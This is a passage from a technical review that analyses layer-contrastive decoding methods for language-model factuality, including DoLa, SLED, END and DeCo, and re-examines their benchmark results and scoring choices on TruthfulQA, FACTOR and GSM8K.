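DoLa's choice of layer does not help to distinguish the two cases, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence it uses to choose is nearly the same in both. If we treat all the other tokens as one, the divergence between the layers is 0.11 bits under late addition and 0.12 bits under late suppression.

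In the third case the correct token has the largest ratio of all, but its final probability of 0.04 is under the threshold of 0.045, so the constraint removes it before the contrast can help. This may be common when a model is confidently wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 settings of layer contrast on confident errors and found no meaningful net gain. It reports a typical rank of 16 for the correct token in Mistral-7B. A token at that rank can't pass DoLa's threshold if the top token has a probability above 40%, because the 14 tokens between them would also have to pass and the total would exceed 100%.

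The fourth case shows how DoLa can choose a wrong token where greedy decoding chooses the correct one. The correct token was already well ahead at the earlier layer, so its probability could grow only a little, and a wrong token whose probability tripled from a low level overtakes it. The constraint prevents this only if the wrong token's probability stays below a tenth of the correct token's.

### Multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA

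Chuang and colleagues reported the following results, in percentages, for ordinary decoding and then for DoLa:

| Measure | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA, MC3 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 22.7 → 34.3 |
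| TruthfulQA, truthful | 30.4 → 42.1 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 50.2 → 54.3 |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 96.3 → 98.3 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 84.5 → 94.7 |
| TruthfulQA, combined | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| TruthfulQA, refusals | 2.9 → 0.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
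| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

MC2 rises by 13 to 23 points and MC3 by 10 to 14, but MC1 improves clearly only for the 7B model, by about 54 of the 817 questions. For the three larger models, MC1 changes by ten questions or fewer, and for one of them it falls. Chuang and colleagues attribute the fall to MC1's volatility. Volatility could account for a small drop at one size, but a method that made true answers much more probable than false ones should also rank the best true answer first more often.

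MC2 and MC3 are hard to interpret partly because of how the scoring treats tokens that fail the plausibility constraint. The answers in the multiple-choice format are fixed, so they may contain such tokens. A score of minus infinity for a single token would rule out the whole answer, so Chuang and colleagues used −1000 instead.

That is still an enormous penalty. Suppose a true answer has an ordinary log-probability of −14 and a false one −10, which gives an MC2 of 1.8%. If one token of the false answer is implausible, meaning it falls below the threshold, that answer's score drops to around −1000 and MC2 jumps to 100%. If the implausible token is in the true answer instead, MC2 drops to zero. The ranking of answers therefore depends largely on how many implausible tokens each contains, and the contrast affects the order only among answers with the same number.

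The order also affects MC1 and MC3. The constraint uses only the final layer's probabilities, so some of the change in these scores may not come from the earlier layers. If every answer contains such a token, MC2 can also become zero divided by zero, because standard computer arithmetic rounds the exponential of −1000, about $10^{-434}$, to zero. The result then depends on how the program handles that division.

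The other detail is the softmax at the end of step 4. Chuang and colleagues left it out for the multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, and only there, because the scores were higher without it. Their tests with LLaMA-7B show by how much, along with the effect of other choices of layer:

| Version | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with the softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
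| DoLa without the softmax (main result) | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |
| Same, always contrasting with layer 0 | 31.6 | 61.7 | 30.1 |
| Same, always contrasting with layer 30 | 34.5 | 68.3 | 40.0 |

Exactly half of the 23-point gain in MC2 comes from leaving out the softmax. Without it, a token's score is no longer a log probability and can be positive, so an additional token can raise an answer's total instead of lowering it.

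The effect could be large if the earlier layer's prediction is nearly flat. *PruneCD* (2025) found that readings from early layers gave almost every token a probability of around $10^{-5}$. Subtracting the logarithm of this probability adds about 11.5 to every token's score. Greedy decoding is unaffected because all candidates for the next token gain equally, and a softmax would cancel the gain. Without the softmax, a ten-token answer gains 115 points and a five-token answer only 58, if all their tokens pass the constraint. A long true answer could then overtake a short false one even though the earlier layer contributed no information. This explains the pattern only if LLaMA's early predictions were this flat, and Chuang and colleagues don't report whether they were.

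The row for layer 0 also makes it hard to attribute the gains to what the late layers add. The layer 0 prediction is made before any layer has processed the prompt, so it depends only on the latest token. Contrasting the final layer with it therefore rewards whatever the whole network contributed, not just what the late layers added. Yet this contrast achieves 88% to 94% of DoLa's gain in MC2 across the four models, and 67% to 84% of its gain in MC3.

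Layer 30 does better still on the 7B model, as does layer 38 on the 13B model. These are the last even-numbered layers before the final one, so the end of the network seems to contain something useful for this format. But the advantage does not carry over to the larger models. Using a fixed layer chosen by validation lowered MC1 relative to ordinary decoding, from 31.7% to 27.9% for the 33B model and from 30.8% to 29.3% for the 65B model.

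### Written answers and refusals

When the models write their own answers, the combined score rises by 12 to 17 points. The 33B model has the largest gain, from 31.7% to 49.1%, although its truthfulness falls from 62.5% to 56.4%. It also refuses to answer far fewer questions, 8.2% instead of 38.1%. A refusal counts as truthful, so replacing it with a real attempt can't raise the truthfulness score, but it usually raises informativeness. For instance, LLaMA-33B declined to comment when asked about the effects of red shoes. With DoLa, it wrote that red shoes make it more difficult to hide, which the judge marked as untruthful but informative.

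The drop in refusals isn't the whole explanation. Leaving out the refusals, as in the earlier calculation for contrastive decoding, gives the share of the remaining answers that were truthful:

| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 28% | 34% | 39% | 38% |
| DoLa | 42% | 48% | 53% | 52% |

The share rises by about 13 points at every size. The two smaller models rarely refused even under ordinary decoding, so refusals alone can't explain their gain. That gain is the best evidence in the paper that DoLa changes the content of answers. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, LLaMA-33B gave the popular answer of July 4, 1776, under greedy decoding and the correct answer of August 2 with DoLa. The comparison is less clear for the two larger models, because with DoLa they answered many questions that they refused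 under ordinary decoding, and those questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

The repetition penalty complicates the comparison because Chuang and colleagues list it among their general settings without making clear whether ordinary decoding also had it. The commands in Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"* don't show this either. The commands for ordinary decoding and for DoLa differ only in the list of layers, and neither sets a penalty, so the penalty depends on the program's defaults.

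The baseline probably ran without the penalty, at least on GSM8K. The penalty hurt ordinary decoding on that benchmark, but the main results list baseline scores of 33.8% and 51.2% for the two largest models, close to the 35.3% and 51.0% that O'Brien and Lewis measured for the same models with greedy decoding. Omitting the penalty from the baseline seems fair for reasoning tasks, since each method then has the setting that suits it.

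On TruthfulQA, the comparison would then change two things at once. The usual implementation of the penalty for this type of model also covers tokens in the prompt, including the suggested reply "I have no comment". The penalty alone could therefore make refusals less frequent and make a model less likely to repeat a misconception in the words of the question. Chuang and colleagues examined the penalty's effect only on StrategyQA and GSM8K, so how much it contributed to the TruthfulQA gains is unknown.

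DoLa also seems to improve aspects of text other than factual accuracy. Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to 80 open-ended questions from 1 to 10, and told it to judge grammar and cohesion and ignore factual accuracy. With DoLa, the average rose from 6.4 to 7.0 for the 7B model, from 7.1 to 8.0 for the 13B model and from 6.9 to 7.8 for the 33B model, and stayed at 8.0 for the 65B model. These answers were sampled, and the plausibility constraint can improve sampled text even without the contrast between layers.

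### Other benchmarks and the choice of layer

The gains on FACTOR are smaller, from 0.2 to 3.7 points, and for the two largest models they are close to zero on the Wikipedia passages. StrategyQA improves by 1 to 4 points. On GSM8K, the three larger models gain 1.3 to 2.8 points and the smallest loses 0.3. The pattern is similar for MPT-7B, the only model of similar size tested from outside the LLaMA family. Its combined TruthfulQA score rises from 26.6% to 46.0%, but its scores on the other benchmarks change by about 3 points at most.

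On all of these other benchmarks, the lowest bucket did best in validation for every model. Chuang and colleagues suggest that long passages contain many tokens that don't depend on facts, for which a contrast with a low layer works better. For StrategyQA, they argue that the low layers lack the ability to reason. Either way, a contrast with layer 4 or 10 includes the effects of all later layers, including the middle ones. The gains would be just as consistent with facts that form in the middle of the network and then remain unchanged.

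To test whether the layer matters, Chuang and colleagues replaced the Jensen-Shannon rule with a random choice and measured accuracy on FACTOR:

| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, ordinary decoding | 58.3 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| News, random layer | 60.0 | 53.8 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| News, DoLa | 62.0 | 62.5 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| Wikipedia, ordinary decoding | 58.6 | 62.6 | 69.5 | 72.2 |
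| Wikipedia, random layer | 59.6 | 54.8 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| Wikipedia, DoLa | 62.2 | 66.2 | 70.3 | 72.4 |

The DoLa paper concludes that choosing layers at random does worse than ordinary decoding. This holds for the three larger models, but the 7B model improved on both sets even with random layers. The choice of layer can still matter a great deal, as the 13B model lost 7 to 8 points with random layers and gained 1 to 4 with DoLa.

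The poor results of random selection don't show that the layer has to change from token to token. A single fixed layer, chosen on one half of the benchmark and tested on the other, beat DoLa in seven of the eight FACTOR comparisons. The chosen layers were all between 2 and 10. Random selection may therefore do badly mainly because it jumps between layers whose predictions are on different scales, which adds noise to a passage's total score.

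Chuang and colleagues prefer the dynamic rule because the best fixed layer depends on the data. For LLaMA-7B, the best layer was 10 on one sample of GSM8K training questions and 2 on another. DoLa scored nearly as high as the best layer on both samples and required testing only 2 to 4 buckets of layers instead of 16 to 40 individual layers. In the final tests, it beat the fixed layer on StrategyQA at every model size and on GSM8K at every size except 13B. The dynamic rule's advantages are therefore mostly convenience and robustness, and its results don't confirm that the layer with the largest divergence is the one just before factual knowledge enters the prediction.

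### Small models and Autocontrastive Decoding

DoLa lowered the scores of GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters. MC1 fell slightly, from 23.5% to 22.9%, and MC3 fell from 20.0% to 16.4%. On FACTOR, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2% for news and from 31.6% to 20.9% for Wikipedia. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that small models have learned too few facts for their layers to differ in a useful way. That may explain why the contrast didn't help, but it doesn't explain why accuracy on FACTOR fell so far. Guessing among FACTOR's four options would give 25%, so the contrast must have tended to favour wrong continuations over right ones.

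Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023) contrasted layers of the same model in *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, a few months before DoLa. Their method, Autocontrastive Decoding, always compares the final layer, layer 24, with layer 12. They trained a new head to predict the next token from layer 12, rather than applying the model's own output head, and kept the rest of the model frozen. They also trained a new head for the final layer so that the two would be comparable.

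They also objected to a score of minus infinity for implausible tokens, because it discards information that matters when a program searches through several continuations or compares a fixed set of answers. Multiple-choice TruthfulQA is a case of the latter. Their solution leaves the probabilities of implausible tokens as they are. The plausible tokens keep their combined probability, which the method redistributes among them according to the contrastive scores:

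$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(S(x)\big) \cdot \sum_{w \in V} p_{\text{final}}(w)$$

Here $V$ is the set of plausible tokens, $S$ is the difference of log-probabilities, and the softmax runs over $V$ only. If the plausible tokens have 75% of the probability before the contrast, they still have 75% afterwards. An implausible token in a fixed answer then lowers the answer's score only as much as under ordinary decoding, which avoids the problem with −1000.

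The method made greedy continuations of Wikipedia passages much less repetitive. A measure of diversity rose from 0.21 to 0.75, while coherence with the prompt rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.63. Human judges rated the texts slightly better than those of GPT-2 XL, which is more than four times as large. The contrast also raised accuracy from 43% to 55% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words that depend on the wider context of a passage. GPT-2 XL scored 51%. But the contrast did not improve the prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text. Gera and colleagues suggest that it strengthens abilities that appear in the higher layers but also introduces other biases.

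They list as a limitation that, anecdotally, the method can also increase hallucination. They give no measurements, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that contrasting layers makes text more factual in general. Chuang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to model size and cite their own failure with GPT-2 in support. Size is a reasonable explanation, but the two methods also differ in their output heads, their choice of layer and their treatment of implausible tokens. Neither paper varies these factors separately.

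The quality of the early prediction may also matter. *PruneCD* attributes DoLa's weak influence on wrong answers to early predictions that spread probability almost evenly across tokens. It argues that the upper layers amplify probabilities shaped by earlier layers, so a prediction taken halfway misses this sharpening. To make the weak prediction more informative, it skips eight intermediate layers after the exit point and runs the state through the remaining ones. This account of the late layers is closer to sharpening an existing prediction than to adding new knowledge, which DoLa relies on.

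### Cost and availability

DoLa runs the model only once per token, so the only extra work is applying the output head to the candidate layers and comparing the results. Chuang and colleagues, generating one text at a time, found that DoLa took 1.01 to 1.08 times as long as ordinary decoding. LLaMA-7B, for example, took 48.0 milliseconds per token instead of 45.4. Memory use rose by about one percentage point or less.

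DoLa requires access to the hidden states of the candidate layers and to the output head. Users can therefore apply it to models they run themselves, but not through an online service that returns only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens. The company that runs such a service could still apply DoLa internally.

DoLa's original code supports only the first generation of LLaMA models and includes its own copy of an old version of Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running language models. Transformers later included DoLa but has since moved it out of the library. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the documentation for a preview of version 5, lists greedy decoding, sampling, beam search and faster generation with a draft model as the supported techniques. It no longer lists DoLa.

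Users can still load DoLa from a separate Hugging Face repository, *transformers-community/dola*, if they allow the library to download and run code from there. The setting "high" selects the upper half of the layers, for short answers, and "low" selects the lower half, for long ones. In models with more than 40 layers, "high" selects the last 20 and "low" the first 20. The instructions recommend setting the repetition penalty, which is off by default, to 1.2. They also advise against using DoLa with small models such as GPT-2, although the example code uses Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 600 million parameters.

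## Using many layers, or restoring an earlier layer's prediction

DoLa contrasts the final layer with one earlier layer at each token. Later methods draw on many layers at once. Most of them, like DoLa, push the output further from the earlier predictions by rewarding tokens whose probability rose on the way to the final layer. A few instead bring the output back towards an earlier prediction, and only these restoring methods rely on late suppression.

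SLED, a method from 2024, pushes a model's output away from the earlier layers. This is not clear from Google's description of SLED as a way of using all of a model's layers, which sounds like averaging them.

### How SLED works

*SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024), short for Self Logits Evolution Decoding, assumes that a model adds factual information step by step from the first layer to the last. If so, the change in the logits from an earlier layer to the final one points roughly towards the truth, and a small further step in that direction should make the output more accurate.

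Suppose the correct next token is $i$. Training would raise its probability by moving the logits at layer $n$ against the gradient $p^{(n)} - e_i$, where $p^{(n)}$ holds the probabilities at that layer and $e_i$ has a 1 for token $i$ and a 0 for every other token. During generation the correct token is unknown, so SLED tries each candidate in turn. It measures how well the candidate's gradient lines up with the actual difference between the logits $z^{(n)}$ at layer $n$ and the final logits $z^{(N)}$:

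$$m_i^{(n)} = \Big[\max\big(\cos(z^{(n)} - z^{(N)},\; p^{(n)} - e_i),\, 0\big)\Big]^2$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposing directions. The full procedure for each new token is as follows:

1. The program reads the logits at every layer and keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest final logits. Zhang and colleagues call $k$ the evolution scale and test values from 5 to 50.
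2. It computes $m_i^{(n)}$ for each of these tokens at every earlier layer.
3. It adds up each token's values across the layers and divides by the total for all tokens. The results $m_i$ sum to one and form the "latent" distribution. Layers where the match is stronger count for more.
4. It adjusts the final logits, where $\alpha$ is a step size called the evolution rate and $\tau$ is the temperature:

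$$\tilde z_i = z_i^{(N)} - \frac{\alpha}{\tau}\big(p_i^{(N)} - m_i\big)$$

5. It sets the logits of all other tokens to a very low value, such as −1000.

The adjustment is one step of gradient descent on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the final distribution is from the latent one. A token's logit rises if its probability is higher in the latent distribution than in the final one, and falls if its probability is lower.

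The direction of the push follows from the cosine's numerator, which determines its sign. Multiplied out over the whole vocabulary, it is

$$\big(z_i^{(N)} - z_i^{(n)}\big) - \sum_j p_j^{(n)}\big(z_j^{(N)} - z_j^{(n)}\big)$$

The first term is how much token $i$'s logit grew after layer $n$. The second is the average growth of all tokens' logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities at layer $n$. A token therefore gets nonzero probability in the latent distribution only if its logit grew more than this average, however likely the token was at layer $n$.

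The table shows one step with $\alpha = 1$ and a single earlier layer for the two invented cases used for DoLa, counting all remaining tokens as one token.

| Case | Token | Earlier layer | Final layer | Latent | After SLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late addition | correct | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.93 | **0.53** |
| | wrong | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| | others | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Late suppression | correct | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.19 |
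| | wrong | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1 | **0.65** |
| | others | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 |

Like DoLa, SLED corrects the answer under late addition and makes the error worse under late suppression. It differs mainly in strength, because it keeps the final logits and, at a temperature of 1, changes each by at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, a wrong token with 95% probability would stay ahead of a correct one with 4%, even if the latent distribution gave the correct token all the probability.

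Zhang and colleagues support their premise with two measurements. On 200 true statements from FACTOR, the final layer of three Llama 2 base models predicted the text better than any earlier layer did. They also computed the cosine with the gradient for the true next token over thousands of tokens. It was mostly positive, which means that the true token's score usually grew more than average. Both measurements cover ordinary text, much of which the model predicts correctly, and neither isolates the questions that a model gets wrong. The results would look the same if the late layers were sharpening predictions that were already correct.

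### Google's description of SLED

SLED takes a weighted average, across layers, of the estimates $m^{(n)}$, which come from differences between each layer and the final one. A post on Google's research blog by two of the paper's co-authors, *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), instead describes a "weighted average of the distributions from all the layers", which would mean averaging the layers' own predictions.

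The distinction matters because averaging the predictions would help under late suppression but not under late addition, the reverse of what SLED does.

The blog's example has the same ambiguity. A shopper buys six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount, and the model writes "6 x 10 =" when it should go on to multiply by 0.9. Rashtchian and Juan say that many intermediate layers predict "x" here instead of "=". In the paper's similar example, about overtime pay, "x" is the top token at most layers, but the tokens listed are the top ones in the latent estimates. A token can lead a layer's latent estimate because its logit rose a lot after that layer, even if the layer itself ranked it low. *SLED* more accurately summarizes its method as contrasting the final logits with early ones, and *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) describes it the same way.

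### SLED's results

The main experiments used Llama 2. The table gives percentages for greedy decoding, DoLa and SLED, in that order. The FACTOR scores are for Wikipedia passages, and "combined" and "refusals" are for written answers to TruthfulQA questions.

| Model | FACTOR | MC1 | Combined | Refusals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 58.2 / 62.5 / 67.3 | 33.2 / 32.6 / 34.2 | 24.0 / 32.3 / 52.9 | 8.5 / 2.6 / 0.1 | 14.0 / 14.7 / 15.0 |
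| 7B chat | 56.8 / 56.7 / 64.7 | 35.6 / 33.4 / 37.1 | 38.7 / 45.8 / 55.7 | 17.5 / 13.1 / 11.0 | 21.1 / 21.0 / 21.2 |
| 13B base | 63.7 / 57.1 / 70.9 | 33.7 / 29.3 / 34.2 | 23.3 / 30.1 / 33.3 | 8.0 / 7.5 / 5.0 | 28.7 / 18.9 / 29.3 |
| 13B chat | 62.1 / 58.1 / 67.5 | 36.5 / 34.5 / 37.1 | 47.1 / 51.2 / 58.9 | 13.6 / 9.7 / 5.3 | 36.5 / 34.6 / 36.5 |
| 70B base | 72.8 / 61.9 / 77.5 | 33.7 / 26.9 / 35.1 | 18.5 / 32.1 / 43.7 | 36.7 / 17.7 / 13.1 | 56.3 / 43.4 / 57.1 |
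| 70B chat | 69.1 / 58.3 / 74.0 | 36.0 / 31.6 / 38.3 | 31.3 / 39.9 / 47.7 | 29.1 / 21.3 / 15.0 | 54.6 / 49.1 / 54.8 |

Compared with greedy decoding, SLED gains 5 to 9 points on FACTOR and 10 to 29 on the combined score, but at most 2.3 on MC1. It gains at most one point on the reasoning tests, and on GSM8K the 7B and 13B chat models each get just one more question right. The combined score rises partly because the models refuse less often. If every refusal was rated truthful, the truthful share of the remaining answers still rose by 8 to 29 points, so the content of the answers changed too.

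The comparison with DoLa is less informative because Zhang and colleagues let DoLa choose among all earlier layers and left out its repetition penalty. The appendix to *SLED* (2024) includes results that Chuang supplied, in which DoLa chose from a smaller set of layers. DoLa's large losses on GSM8K disappear in these results. For example, the 70B base model with DoLa scores 56.9% instead of 43.4%. SLED then leads DoLa on GSM8K by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

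The appendix also helps to explain DoLa's large gains on MC2. Chuang and colleagues had omitted the final softmax for DoLa in the multiple-choice format but not for the baseline. Zhang and colleagues omitted it for ordinary decoding as well, and this alone raised MC2 by 6 to 18 points:

| Model | Ordinary, with softmax | Ordinary, without | DoLa, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 43.4 | 59.4 | 62.1 |
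| 13B base | 44.3 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| 70B base | 53.6 | 61.1 | 60.3 |
| 7B chat | 51.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| 13B chat | 53.3 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| 70B chat | 56.3 | 64.2 | 54.5 |

When DoLa and the baseline are scored the same way, DoLa's gain in MC2 shrinks to between 1 and 3 points for three of the models, and the other three score lower than the baseline. SLED gains 1 to 6 points over a baseline scored the same way.

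SLED also improved on greedy decoding for other model families. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 59.5% to 67.2% on FACTOR and from 38.9% to 42.2% on MC1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 74.0% to 76.9% on FACTOR and from 44.8% to 48.4% on MC1. Gemma-7B gained 5 points on FACTOR but less than one point on MC1, and Mixtral, which uses only part of its network for each token, had similar results. DoLa with all layers as candidates scored below greedy decoding on FACTOR for six of the eight models, and Gemma-7B's score dropped from 60.4% to 36.1%.

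The gains were smaller on plain factual questions. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B-Chat improved from 44.4% to 47.6%, compared with 45.2% for DoLa, while the 13B chat model improved only from 63.0% to 63.3%. The blog post adds three newer model families (Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral) and reports improvements of up to 16% over both the original model and DoLa on two datasets, but it shows the scores for each model only in a chart.

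Reading every layer slows decoding. With $k = 20$, SLED took about 1.3 times as long per token as greedy decoding for Llama-2-7B and 1.7 times as long for the 70B model. The blog post's figure of 4% is the extra time compared with DoLa, which was slower than usual because it also used every layer as a candidate.

*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports consulting SLED's developers to get an implementation that worked on recent models, and choosing the evolution rate and scale separately for each model on GSM8K. Its results for Llama 2 agreed with SLED's original results.

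### How much of SLED's gain comes from the layers

SLED shifts the logits of the top $k$ tokens in the final prediction and gives every other token a very large penalty. Like DoLa's penalty for implausible tokens, this penalty depends only on the final layer and can decide the ranking when the answers are fixed, as in FACTOR.

Zhang and colleagues varied both settings on a subset of FACTOR, and the results make it possible to separate the two effects. At an evolution rate of 0.01 and a temperature of 1, the layers can change a logit by at most 0.01, so almost nothing of the latent distribution remains. The table shows what happened with $k = 10$:

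| Model | Greedy | DoLa | SLED, $\alpha = 0.01$ | SLED, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | 52.0 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 64.0 | 54.5 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama-2-13B base | 57.0 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

At least three quarters of the gain appears even when the layers have practically no influence. The most likely cause is the penalty on other tokens, although another difference in how the program scores greedy decoding could also contribute. A step size of 2 adds only 2 to 2.5 points.

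Zhang and colleagues report results for two variants in the appendix that fit this explanation. One uses only the latent distribution, without the final logits. The other averages the raw differences between layers, scaled to a fixed range. On FACTOR, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 56.8% with greedy decoding, 63.6% and 62.7% with the two variants, and 65.2% with the full method. The three methods use the layers quite differently but gave similar gains, which would be expected if most of the gain came from something they share.

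The variants differed much more on TruthfulQA. The latent distribution alone had an MC1 of 25.2%, ten points below greedy decoding, while the full method reached 37.1%. So the latent distribution is unreliable by itself and works at best as a small correction to the final prediction. This is evidence against the view that it contains facts the model has encoded but does not output.

### Other methods that reward growth across layers

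DoLa uses the same earlier layer to judge every candidate token. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, object that different tokens gain probability at different layers. Their method, END, computes a score for each token from its own probabilities over a range of middle to high layers. It first divides them by their sum, so that they show only the shape of the token's development:

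$$q_l(v) = \frac{P_l(v)}{\sum_{i} P_i(v)}, \qquad E(v) = -\sum_l q_l(v)\log q_l(v)$$

The entropy $E$ is low if the token had nearly all its probability in one or two layers, and high if its probability hardly changed across layers. (The paper omits the minus sign from the second formula, but its explanation requires one.) The method multiplies the token's final probability by $e^{-\lambda E(v)}$. Based on validation runs, Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 1 and 3 for written answers and between 0.25 and 0.5 for the other tests.

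Over four layers, a token with constant probability has an entropy of 1.39, so with $\lambda = 2$ its score is divided by 16. A token that appears only in the last layer keeps its full score. In the two cases used for SLED, END with $\lambda = 2$ picks the correct token under late addition (0.13 against 0.11) and the wrong one under late suppression (0.17 against 0.08). It therefore usually changes scores in the same direction as DoLa. But entropy ignores the order of the layers, so a token that fell from 40% to 2% gets the same factor as one that rose from 2% to 40% through the same probabilities in reverse.

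Wu and colleagues based the method on an example from Llama-2-7B. When the model was about to write "Sun Yat-sen", the probability of "Sun" rose sharply in the higher layers, but so did those of other names and titles, including "Li", "Ma", "Lin" and "Chen". A sharp rise therefore indicates that a token is a name, not that it is the right name. A method that rewards such tokens should produce more specific answers and fewer refusals, and its results on TruthfulQA largely follow this pattern:

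| Model | Truthful | Informative | Combined | Refusals | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 58.4 → 66.7 | 80.5 → 94.1 | 39.4 → 61.2 | 20.3 → 5.5 | 33.5 → 34.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 63.7 → 69.2 | 73.9 → 92.0 | 37.7 → 62.6 | 26.8 → 7.2 | 37.3 → 37.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 70.3 → 76.9 | 80.4 → 96.9 | 51.2 → 74.1 | 26.1 → 5.3 | 48.7 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 73.6 → 70.8 | 66.8 → 88.9 | 40.8 → 62.1 | 34.2 → 8.6 | 42.8 → 42.8 |

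The combined scores rise by more than 20 points, while MC1 rises by less than one point. The written answers improve partly because the model refuses less often, but the truthful share of the non-refused answers also rises, from about 48% to 65% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. On the same model, DoLa reached a combined score of 49.0% and an MC1 of 33.7%.

END improves factual recall modestly. With END, Llama-2-7B-Chat's TriviaQA score rose from 44.4% to 46.9%, slightly less than with SLED. DoLa scored 45.2% in both papers. On the three parts of FACTOR, END scored between 0.2 and 1.7 points above greedy decoding, while DoLa scored below greedy decoding on all three, by 17 points on Expert.

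Some methods extend the trend in predictions across layers beyond the last layer. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, extrapolate the probabilities of critical tokens beyond the last layer before contrasting them with a lower one. They argue that earlier methods wrongly assume that the final layer is the most reliable. He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, apply linear regression to the logits' trajectory from lower to higher layers and adjust the next-token probabilities accordingly. They report improvements of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K. A straight line can extend a trend, but it can also smooth out a sudden jump in the last layers, so such a method may not always change probabilities in the same direction as DoLa. *LayerCake* (2025) is closer to DoLa and uses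 a "token-aware" form of contrastive decoding within a model's layers.

### Does the choice of layer matter?

These methods differ widely in how they select or weight layers. Das and colleagues, for example, choose the lower layer by the entropy of each layer's prediction, without reference to the final layer.

Zhang and colleagues found that, on a tenth of GSM8K, DoLa did worse with all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B as candidates than with only the first 16. DoLa picks the layer that differs most from the final one. If that layer marked the point just before facts enter the prediction, the extra candidates shouldn't have hurt. SLED did best with all layers but also performed well with a single one. For methods that push away from earlier layers' predictions, choosing the exact layer therefore seems less important than avoiding unsuitable ones.

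Subbalakshmi and colleagues use the layers without moving any token's score towards or away from an earlier prediction. Their decoder, CoCoA, generates candidate spans of several tokens and ranks each span $S$ by

$$\log p_S - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{MLDS}(S)$$

where the middle-layer disagreement score, or MLDS, is higher when the representations in the middle layers disagree more. Suppose one span has a log-probability of −6.0 and a disagreement score of 0.5, and another has −6.5 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 2$ the totals are −7.0 and −6.7, so Subbalakshmi and colleagues' rule picks the less probable but more stable span. A second version of the decoder gates the penalty by self-information, a measure of how improbable a text is. Neither version can help when the model is consistently wrong, because a familiar misconception may produce very little disagreement.

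### Adding an earlier prediction back

The clearest example of a restoring method is Dynamic Correction Decoding (DeCo), designed for models that describe images. These models often mention objects that are not in the picture. *MLLM can see?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduces DeCo, proposes that the model recognises the real objects in earlier layers, and that its learned patterns of what usually appears in a text then suppress them.

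For a model of 32 layers, DeCo first collects the most probable final tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. It then looks for the highest probability that any of these candidates reaches between layers 20 and 28, and takes the layer where this happens as the anchor layer $A$. Finally it adds the anchor layer's logits to the final ones:

$$z = z^{(N)} + \alpha \cdot p_{\max} \cdot z^{(A)}$$

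Here $p_{\max}$ is the top probability at the anchor layer, so a confident earlier prediction has more influence than an uncertain one. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.6. DeCo adds the earlier logits, which DoLa subtracts. In the late suppression case from the SLED table, DeCo with $\alpha = 0.6$ gives the correct token a probability of 37% and the wrong token 34%. In the late addition case, the wrong token still leads, with 51% to the correct token's 17%.

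### Evidence that the right object was present earlier

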